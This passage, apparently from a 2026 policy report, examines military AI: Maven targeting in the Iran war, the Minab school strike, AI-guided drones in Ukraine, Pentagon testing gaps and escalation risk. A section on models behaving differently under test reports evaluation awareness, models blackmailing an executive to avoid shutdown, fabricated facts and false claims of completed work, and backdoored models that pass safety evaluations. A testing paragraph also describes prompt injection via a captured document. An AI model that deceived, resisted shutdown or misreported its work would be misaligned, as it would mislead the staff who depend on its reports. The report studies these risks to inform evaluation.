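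Most of the campaign could not have happened without air superiority, which means enough control of the sky to operate without serious interference. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said on 21 March that US forces had air superiority over Iran and had flown more than 8,000 combat flights, according to Minot Daily News (2026). Without Maven, by contrast, the campaign would probably have been slower and needed many more staff.

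The staffing estimate comes from the exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues add that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. These gains are large even if the comparison is generous to Maven. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, and the figure of 20 leaves out the engineers and data specialists the soldiers depended on. The comparison also measures only how efficiently a staff works, not whether the strikes achieved anything.

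Faster warnings to pilots are probably the clearest benefit. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, as saying that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 260 kilometres in 20 minutes, but less than one kilometre in three seconds. A warning that used to arrive after the aircraft had passed a missile battery could now arrive in time for the pilot to avoid it. Conley was judging his own command's tool, but it is easy to see how it would save lives.

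### How often Maven is right

The best public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. In tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified 60 per cent of objects, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

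A less accurate system can still find more real targets if it works much faster. Suppose an analyst examines 100 images in an hour and labels 84 correctly, while software examines 10,000 in the same time and labels 6,000 correctly. The software labels about 70 times as many images correctly but makes 4,000 mistakes instead of 16. Whether that helps depends on how many of those mistakes people catch before a strike.

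The 60 per cent figure does not mean that 40 per cent of the strikes on Iran hit the wrong target, because many targets came from existing lists and analysts were supposed to check what the software found. Image recognition has improved since 2024, so Maven may now do better, but the Pentagon has published no newer results and no independent body tests the system. Intelligence officials have set a goal of making 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven, but this is another measure of output unless somebody defines and checks quality.

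A military can assess a strike's accuracy by studying the damage afterwards, but officials may not welcome the findings. According to a source quoted in a CNN report carried by the Californian television station KEYT, Hegseth and the White House were angry with the leaders of the Defense Intelligence Agency after the press covered an agency analysis that contradicted President Trump's claims of effectiveness. The agency's director later lost his job. Other analysts may have concluded that it is safer to report success.

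### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, compared dozens of sources and named the victims.

| Source of the count | Deaths | Children among them |
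|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 168 | Most of the dead |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |

The first count was probably too high. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said the explosions had left about 40 per cent of the bodies unidentifiable at first, and the prosecutor lowered the total after further investigation. The two later counts are close, even though Airwars did its own research.

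The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's preliminary findings matched satellite images and videos pointing to US responsibility. Israel denied any role, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on an American target list, perhaps because it was mistaken for a military site. The United States said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base, but had not formally admitted harming civilians by June, according to Airwars.

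The mistake seems to have begun with old information. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school. Iranian business listings also mentioned the school. Reviewers normally recheck a target in the day or two before a strike, but those with only outdated information had little reason to doubt that the whole site was military.

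The Decoder reported that a US government analyst had noted in 2019 that the site was a school, but the intelligence systems were not connected and the people choosing targets never saw the note. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the old database of foreign military sites and its delayed replacement. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the agency did not directly address them and described its analysts' work as thorough.

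The Pentagon's software for developing targets also displayed more general warnings. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored its repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

There is no public evidence that AI chose the school. Officials told the *Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause and that Claude, the language model in Maven, "does not directly create targets". Kane and Chaudhry also think the evidence points to failures across the targeting system rather than a single AI error. But they write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the first day's targets. This is compatible with the officials' account if Claude helped staff summarise and rank sites already on the list.

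A weaker charge is that staff relied on AI too much. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that press reports citing US officials blame this overreliance, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. The charge is hard to assess without knowing whether staff relied on AI to find the site, rank it or check it.

Albergotti argues the opposite, that AI would probably have prevented the strike. Software can compare old and new satellite images of thousands of sites, or check each site against a public map, and flag anything odd for a person to review. That is a sensible use of AI, but CNN's sources describe people who ignored automatic warnings, so another source of warnings might not have helped.

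The companies involved have said little about the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Both companies have an interest in avoiding blame. If Amodei does not know what role Claude had, a supplier may be unable to learn from its model's mistakes in war.

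In September 2026, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that they concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. This fits the evidence about old data, since a missile can hit where planners aimed it even if they are wrong about what is there. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

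The Pentagon assigned its own investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to KEYT. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released any findings.

Minab partly supports both critics of haste and people who stress institutions. If CNN's sources are right, officials skipped a check to save time on a day when they struck 1,000 targets. But the note from 2019 had gone unread for about six years, so the pace of the war didn't cause the failure to connect the databases. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

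### What the strikes achieved

According to The Washington Institute, Cooper said the United States had met its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, argued in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. They were judging different things, since strikes can destroy many ships and launchers without making a government give in.

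Later events have made Cooper's claim harder to defend. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son replaced him. In late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking US forces in the region and attacking oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade.

Running out of targets did not end the war either. In July, Cooper reportedly told his superiors that the target list was "mostly exhausted". At half the pace, US forces would have needed 76 days instead of 38 to strike 13,000 targets, but they would still have run out of targets without ending the war.

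Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) blames the much older idea that bombing alone can win a war, and counts Iran as another example of its failure. On that view, AI made a poor strategy more efficient. AI may still have saved American aircraft or destroyed missiles that Iran would have fired, but it did not produce the result US leaders wanted.

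### Guided drones in Ukraine

Neither Russia nor Ukraine controls the air over the whole front, and cheap drones do much of what aircraft did over Iran. Some of the AI therefore runs on the drones themselves. It is used mainly for terminal guidance, which steers the drone to its target when jamming cuts the pilot's link.

CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, but guidance would be worth buying even if the real gain were much smaller. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a guidance module $300. Each hit then costs about $3,300 if 15 per cent of drones hit without guidance, and about $1,070 if 75 per cent hit with it. The module would lower the cost per hit as long as it raised the hit rate from 15 per cent to more than 24 per cent.

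The Bumblebee, an attack drone funded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, uses this kind of guidance. Ukrainian forces began using it by early 2025, and *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring and thousands since. These figures count flights, not hits. Russian engineers who studied captured Bumblebees praised the quality of the components and expected the technology to prove effective. They had little reason to flatter an enemy weapon, but they were predicting its performance rather than measuring it.

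AI has been less successful at finding targets. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer whom Livingstone interviewed, said automatic targeting captures less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". Following a vehicle a pilot has just pointed out is much easier than noticing one under a net. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, judged in June 2025 that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not yet arrived, because neither side was using drones with advanced AI on a large scale.

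AI also competes with simpler technology. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, so radio jamming cannot affect them. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it solves much the same problem as terminal guidance and keeps a person in control until impact.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Operation Spider's Web, shows how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) cites it as a case in which AI-assisted drone coordination went from prototype to battle within a single campaign. But Ukraine had also smuggled the drones deep into Russia in lorries and launched them close to parked bombers, and this secrecy and surprise would have made the attack dangerous even if humans had piloted every drone remotely without AI.

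Kreps's other Ukrainian example, Delta, is more like Maven. It combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, and its developers add features within days while units are fighting. This gives commanders a shared picture of the battle much sooner, which helps an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy. It is not known how many more targets Ukraine has destroyed because of Delta.

### What the Lancet figures show

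The Lancet is a Russian drone that flies into its target and explodes. Ruzic's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* cites open-source trackers that recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024. Each drone costs between $30,000 and $35,000, while its targets, such as self-propelled guns and air-defence launchers, often cost several million. At $35,000 each, the 2,800 drones cost about $98 million, roughly as much as three American MQ-9 Reapers.

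Russia claims that 77.7 per cent of Lancet drones hit their targets. The true figure could be far lower, because Russia has a motive to exaggerate and trackers rely heavily on videos published by drone crews, who are less likely to publish misses.

If a hit destroys a $3 million target, a $35,000 Lancet needs to succeed only about once in 86 attempts to destroy more value than it costs. Many hits only damage the target, so the real threshold is higher, but the drone would still be a bargain even if Russia's claim were several times too high.

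AI's contribution is much less clear. Some Lancets carry smuggled Nvidia computing modules for autonomous targeting, and the maker has added automatic detection and tracking to an export version of the Lancet's scout drone. But the basic method works without AI. In January 2026, for example, a scout drone sent back the coordinates of a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun near Kharkiv, and a Lancet destroyed it. The public figures do not allow a fair test, which would compare the hit rates of Lancets with and without the software against similar targets.

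The number of drones matters at least as much as their guidance in this war. British drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, according to a British minister whom Ruzic cites. If CSIS's estimate is right, AI guidance multiplies the hits from each drone by about five, so an army that also had ten times as many drones would get about fifty times as many hits. AI therefore adds the most hits for a side that already has many drones. Both sides do, so AI has not given either a decisive advantage.

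### India's Akashteer

India's Akashteer system links radars and air-defence units so that they share one picture of the sky. Kreps writes that India deployed the system in 2024 before fully codifying the procedures for using it, and credits it with a short-term advantage. Indian officials praised its performance against Pakistani drones and missiles in May 2025. They have not published data that would separate the software's contribution from that of the guns and missiles it directed, and the fighting lasted only four days, so it is unclear whether deploying Akashteer that early was wise.

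### Whether the American lead is narrowing

Paul Scharre argued in June 2026 that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the US military's lead over other countries. The war with Iran gives this some support. Iran could not stop American aircraft from striking 13,000 targets, but months later it could still attack US forces and keep most tankers out of the strait. The United States has also begun to copy Iran's cheap drones, and Central Command's equipment list includes LUCAS, a one-way attack drone modelled on the Shahed.

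The lead in conventional air power still looks secure. The Pentagon reported 13 American service members dead by 8 April, a small number for a campaign of more than 10,000 missions. But the gap has narrowed between what that power can destroy and what a weaker country can do to resist it.

Low cost explains more of this than AI does. Iran's long-range drones mostly fly to coordinates entered before launch, so their software can be simple. AI could narrow the lead further by helping cheap weapons hit moving targets such as tankers and missile launchers. The smuggled chips in Russia's Lancet drones show that the parts are hard to keep from rivals. An early start with AI guidance may therefore give the United States only a brief advantage.

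## Whether testing can keep up with fielding

The best public figures on Maven's accuracy come from tests in 2024, and the Pentagon has since begun replacing the system's language model. The Pentagon also wants to give users new commercial models within 30 days of release. Whether testers can identify a model's strengths and weaknesses in that time depends mostly on work done before it arrives.

### What a test of a general model involves

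Kane and Chaudhry recommend giving the same task to people and to the model, using classified data from real operations. For example, a model that finds 80 per cent of the likely missile launchers in a set of intelligence reports does better than analysts who find 70 per cent but worse than those who find 90. The reports should also contain the gaps, misspelt place names and contradictions that analysts normally face. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, most standard tests of AI, known as benchmarks, use clean data and unambiguous tasks. The Pentagon's AI office has published guidelines for testing models, but CSIS found that they lacked a working collection of benchmarks for military tasks.

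Some researchers have built their own tests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three models through 90 simulated crises and recorded how often each model chose civilian or dual-use targets and how many civilian casualties it tolerated. The paper called the models' targeting "concerning and unpredictable". Newer models have replaced those three, so the paper's scoring method is now more useful than its results.

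Testers also have to act as the enemy. They might plant false reports or try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read. For example, a captured document could contain an instruction to leave a certain air base out of the summary. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to expect poor connections or none in most future operations, so testers should also cut the network.

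Other trials need the model's actual users to work at wartime speed. A staff that catches most of the model's mistakes on a quiet morning may miss them on the third night of a campaign. Testers have to repeat all the trials whenever the supplier updates the model.

The rarer a model's mistakes must be, the more trials testers need. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 3/n. They need about 300 faultless trials to show that it errs less than 1 per cent of the time, and about 3,000 to show less than 0.1 per cent. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so showing an error rate below 1 per cent in each of ten conditions, such as fog, jamming or a new decoy, would take about 3,000 trials even if the model made no mistakes.

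Most of the time needed to evaluate a model goes into preparation. Experts have to collect test cases and agree on the right answers, which could take months, but computers can then run each new model through thousands of cases quickly. Only the trials with operators take about as long every time. A military could probably do a useful evaluation within 30 days of a model's release, but only if it already had the cases, computers and staff.

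The Pentagon does not yet have most of what it would need to test AI as fast as it fields it. Kane and Chaudhry write that it relies on benchmarks from its suppliers, who have an interest in good results. Its own computing facilities take six to 18 months to get approved, or more than two years for classified or complex systems, and a new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance.

### Models that behave differently in a test

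A model can also score well in testing after learning the wrong goal. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI in national security, explains how this can happen without anyone noticing. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the right-hand end. A targeting program could fail in a similar way if every launcher in its training images stood beside a road.

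More capable models can also detect when they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more, so its ordinary test results probably made it look safer than it was.

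The most alarming results come from artificial scenarios. In one, leading models regularly blackmailed a fictional executive to stop a company from shutting them down. CNAS accepts that some critics reasonably found such scenarios unrealistic, and that models have so far misbehaved less seriously in actual use. But when OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations typical of ordinary use, the model sometimes knowingly invented facts and citations, and claimed to have done things it had not. A military staff could make a fatal mistake if a model falsely claimed to have checked a building against a list of protected sites.

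Developers have since replaced these models, and CNAS notes that some later releases were more capable and better behaved. Even so, the unfamiliar conditions of war make hidden faults more likely to appear. Testers could make trials look more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. If the Pentagon rejects every model that reveals such an intention, developers may train their models to hide it without removing it. Testing outputs alone may miss other faults. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they met a particular trigger, and those models passed standard safety evaluations. CNAS concludes that for high-stakes uses, buyers need to understand how a developer trained its model.

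### Security approval and performance testing

Before software can run on a military network, an official has to grant it an "authority to operate", which certifies that its security risk is acceptable. According to Kane and Chaudhry, this can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, nobody reported a wait of less than six months. If a supplier releases a new model every four months, a force that waits 16 months gets a version that is four releases old, so advocates of speed are right to criticize this delay.

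A security review does not show whether software does its job well. A model could be safe for the network and still mistake a lorry for a launcher. Software can also work despite security faults, as Anduril said the Army's new command network did in a field test.

Kane and Chaudhry therefore want the Pentagon to handle security and performance checks differently. Security officials would give fast-changing models provisional approval and keep monitoring them. Independent evaluators would still have to establish how well a model performs before a targeting staff could use it. Congress has already written into law both continuous authorisation and reciprocity, under which one service accepts another's approval. In practice, the second service often still repeats the whole review. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive rules on both kinds of testing, so it could speed up security checks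 without weakening performance checks.

### The cut to the operational testing office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's main independent judge of whether weapons work. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including one over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In his memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he allowed seven days to issue the dismissal notices and promised savings of more than $300 million a year. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of new systems.

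Estimates of the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office depend on the starting point. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put it at more than half of a staff of 94. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that civilian posts fell from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30.

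The office has since regained some posts. A breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 posts in May 2025, which is fewer than 126, then 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The office also reduced the number of weapons programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. On these figures, it had about three programmes per post before the staff cut and nearly four in January 2026.

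The office probably lost more capacity than that ratio suggests. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in unfamiliar fields, and Breaking Defense mentions gaps in electronic warfare. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but staff warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach units with undocumented faults.

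The office gives fast-track programmes little scrutiny. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a route that lets the services skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid testing. In August, members of Congress urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and complained that the office's annual reports had disappeared from its website, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

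More staff alone would not let the office test AI properly. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has not adapted its methods to general models that change every few months. A chatbot for administrative work might also never appear on the office's list, because it is not a weapons programme.

### Staff and coordination for responsible AI

The Pentagon's AI office has a Responsible AI Division, whose job includes building trust in AI through testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) says the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that by then the division had filled only three of its ten posts. The services do much of the work themselves, so three people do not have to oversee 378 uses alone. But officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill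 the vacancies during a restructuring.

A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, adds that during the gap, officials in four parts of the department ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. A Marine Corps response to GAO's survey said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems. An Air Force response said that suppliers' models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms, and CNAS thinks buyers need some of that information.

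GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and four had identified no operational risks. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after fielding, while three did not know whether there would be any. Ten cases are too few to represent the whole department.

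Hegseth's January 2026 strategy did not cause most of these gaps. GAO ran its survey in the summer of 2025, and the council stopped meeting before he took office. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. This evidence fits the institutional view better than the case against haste, although the same small staff now has more models to deal with because of the strategy.

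### Late demonstrations and missing evaluators

Kane and Chaudhry are slightly too harsh in concluding that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for demonstrating the seven pace-setting projects. One of the seven, GenAI.mil, was already in wide use, and the Pentagon had announced another, Agent Network, in late June, though an announcement does not show that the system works. Executive Gov reported that Agent Network's software continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported concerns about how the Pentagon would govern such agents.

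AI agents are especially hard to test because small mistakes can build up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 82 per cent of the time. Testing each step separately would make the agent look far more dependable than it is. A single successful demonstration would not reveal the problem either, so meeting the July deadline would have proved little about reliability.

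Congress has tried to create more capacity for proper testing. Its defence law for fiscal 2026 authorised a sandbox for trying out AI away from live operations, a team from several offices to evaluate models, and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for oversight. By mid-August the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

### Monitoring after fielding

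No single test is enough for software that keeps changing. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of the operational testing office, suggest that front-line units run controlled trials of small, reversible updates alongside proven systems. Monitoring these trials can reveal faults that a laboratory would miss, since an enemy's newest decoy appears first at the front.

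For example, experts could recheck 50 randomly chosen outputs from a system every day. If the system is normally wrong 5 per cent of the time, they would expect about ten mistakes in four days. If a new decoy doubled the error rate, they would expect about 20. With the normal error rate, they would see that many mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, so they would probably know within a week that something had changed.

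This works only if the experts can learn the right answers, which is often impossible after a strike. The Pentagon could also track how often analysts reject the software's proposals, but a low rejection rate may mean only that they have stopped checking. Continuous monitoring is therefore better than a single test for catching changes that people can observe. To catch rare or hidden mistakes, militaries still need trials in which testers know the answers beforehand.

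Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon tracked the effects of its AI tools. A former senior military official suggested that "the pace and the urgency" of fielding might be the reason.

Staff on other programmes also need to know about the faults that monitoring finds. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that the acceleration strategy drew on seven years of "hard-won lessons from Project Maven". A month earlier, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI. The department agreed to change its policy.

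### Whether trusted tests speed up adoption

Schmidt and Guertin argue that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they do not know. As former heads of the testing office, they are naturally sympathetic to its work, but some evidence supports their view. The West Point cadets relied more on AI when the instructions described it as thoroughly tested, and a warship captain postponed an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis because of doubts about it.

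Maven has spread quickly without any recent public results on its accuracy, so people don't need a test report to start using software. Office workers can judge a chatbot by using it, because they can see when it produces a bad draft. But commanders usually have no experience of how a targeting model will perform against a new enemy, so they have to rely on tests. The argument that testing speeds adoption is therefore much stronger for combat systems than for office tools.

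Even in combat, a realistic test will sometimes show that a system isn't good enough and delay it. Realistic trials of the Mark 14 torpedo in the 1930s would probably have slowed its adoption, and submarine crews would have been better off.

### Losing a supplier

Independent tests would also make it easier to change suppliers, which the Pentagon had to do after its break with Anthropic in 2026. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) explains that the Pentagon believed it needed the most capable models, without Anthropic's restrictions, to stay ahead of competitors. After Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk.

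The legal dispute was still unresolved in November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation under a different law, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

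Any supplier can go bankrupt, withdraw a product or fall out with the government. The Pentagon has little basis for comparing a supplier's model with a replacement if it relies on that supplier's own benchmarks. Owning the test cases and keeping a record of the old model's performance would let it run the same tests on every candidate and see which faults are new. Trump's June memorandum makes this more urgent, because it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that limit how the military uses their technology. Kane and Chaudhry point out that this requirement favours the least restrictive suppliers at a time when the Pentagon cannot independently verify what any of them deliver.

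## Whether faster adoption makes escalation more likely

Escalation is growth in the scale or violence of a conflict. It is inadvertent when it results from steps that nobody meant to enlarge the war, such as sinking a ship without realising how much the other side will mind. Between nuclear powers, the harm from one such misjudgement could outweigh any advantage AI brings. But AI has not yet played a decisive part in any nuclear crisis, and Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect.

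Most of the arguments describe one of four routes to escalation. Each route is a sequence of events, and it fails if any one of them doesn't happen.

| Route | Steps | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to decide | One side uses AI to strike faster; its rival fears losing its leaders or weapons before it can respond; the rival lets local commanders launch, or plans to launch on a warning alone; a false warning leads to an attack | Leaders give up control over nuclear weapons |
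| An accident taken for an attack | A faulty system hits the wrong thing or reports missiles that do not exist; leaders cannot tell whether the enemy meant it; they retaliate | Leaders retaliate before they check |
| Automated systems reacting to each other | Both sides station autonomous weapons close together; one weapon misreads a movement and fires; the other side's weapons fire back; the fighting spreads before people can stop it | Both sides let machines start an attack |
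| Fragile networks | A force comes to depend on its networks; an enemy could cripple it by attacking them first; each side fears that the other will; one of them strikes | A leader believes a first strike would prevent serious retaliation |

### Less time to decide

Horowitz made the argument about time in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject, he was concerned that autonomous weapons can act faster and may leave people with less control. Fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner, but NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that the country may also lose sooner. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours might save time by removing a check on nuclear launch, either letting commanders launch on their own authority or planning to launch as soon as its sensors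 indicate an attack.

The Soviet Union built a nuclear retaliation system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It may even have eased the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch quickly, since they could wait for confirmation of an attack if retaliation did not depend on their survival.

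Horowitz doubts that most governments would automate their nuclear weapons, because leaders want to control those weapons themselves and their war plans already allow for conventional defeat. He expects the decision to depend on how confident a country is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States can wait because its submarines are hard to find, but North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate. If he is right, faster American targeting could lead an opponent to adopt dangerous nuclear procedures even if the United States remained careful with its own.

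Faster software could also give leaders more time to decide. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If detecting and confirming a launch takes 10 minutes, leaders have about 20 left. If AI cut the time for detection and confirmation to 5 minutes, they would have about 25. But the extra time helps only if the warning is reliable.

### Two false alarms

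On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States, as did screens at the Pentagon and other command posts. The attack looked realistic because it came from exercise data, usually described as a training tape, that simulated a Soviet strike and had got into the live warning system.

NORAD officers checked satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles, and within about six minutes they concluded the warning was false. By then fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of such errors. The following June, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. NORAD later set up a separate centre so that staff no longer had to test software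 on the live system.

The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when Oko, a system of early-warning satellites, reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust Oko. Ground radars found nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

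There is good evidence that Oko entered service before it was ready. Only seven of its first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. The Soviet military still put the system on combat duty in 1982, and Petrov said afterwards that he had known it was unfinished. More testing might not have prevented the alarm, because the error required an unusual alignment of sun, clouds and satellite. The Soviet Union later reduced the danger by checking Oko's reports against a satellite in a different orbit.

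Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate the danger, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors would have had no confirmation from radar. During both alarms, people avoided disaster by checking the warning against other evidence. Neither system used machine learning. An AI warning system would have another problem, because its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks.

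### People who receive an AI warning

Petrov was suspicious partly because Oko was new and unreliable. He might have believed a system with a better record. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an undergraduate thesis experiment that put 113 people in a similar position. In each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had attacked.

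In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger. Two of the three groups also saw an AI assessment, which put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first. One of these groups had already seen the AI make an obvious mistake. The percentages in Tao's summary correspond to these numbers of people:

| Group | Launched a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |
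| AI with no earlier mistake | 11 of 35 (31.4%) |
| AI with one obvious earlier mistake | 4 of 44 (9.1%) |

The result is a warning about automation bias, but the groups were small and 68 per cent of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human. People might have followed any adviser who had been right four times, in which case the problem would not be specific to AI.

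Tao recommends showing operators a serious failure during training. This is cheap and quick enough that even a military in a hurry could do it. Choosing the right failures is harder, because a military that has barely tested a system does not know how it is likely to fail.

### Accidents with real weapons

An accidental strike does not always lead to retaliation either. In March 2022 India mistakenly fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. Nobody died, and India admitted the mistake two days later. Pakistan protested but did not strike back. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, many Iranian leaders believed the United States had done it on purpose, but about two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq instead of widening the war.

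Circumstances helped limit escalation in both cases. India and Pakistan were at peace and the missile was unarmed, while Iran was exhausted after eight years of war. Pakistan might have reacted very differently to the same missile during a crisis, when it was expecting an attack.

### Machines that react to each other

The best-known attempt to explore escalation between automated forces is a war game in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its players imagined a future in which China dominated East Asia and every side had autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the main moves.

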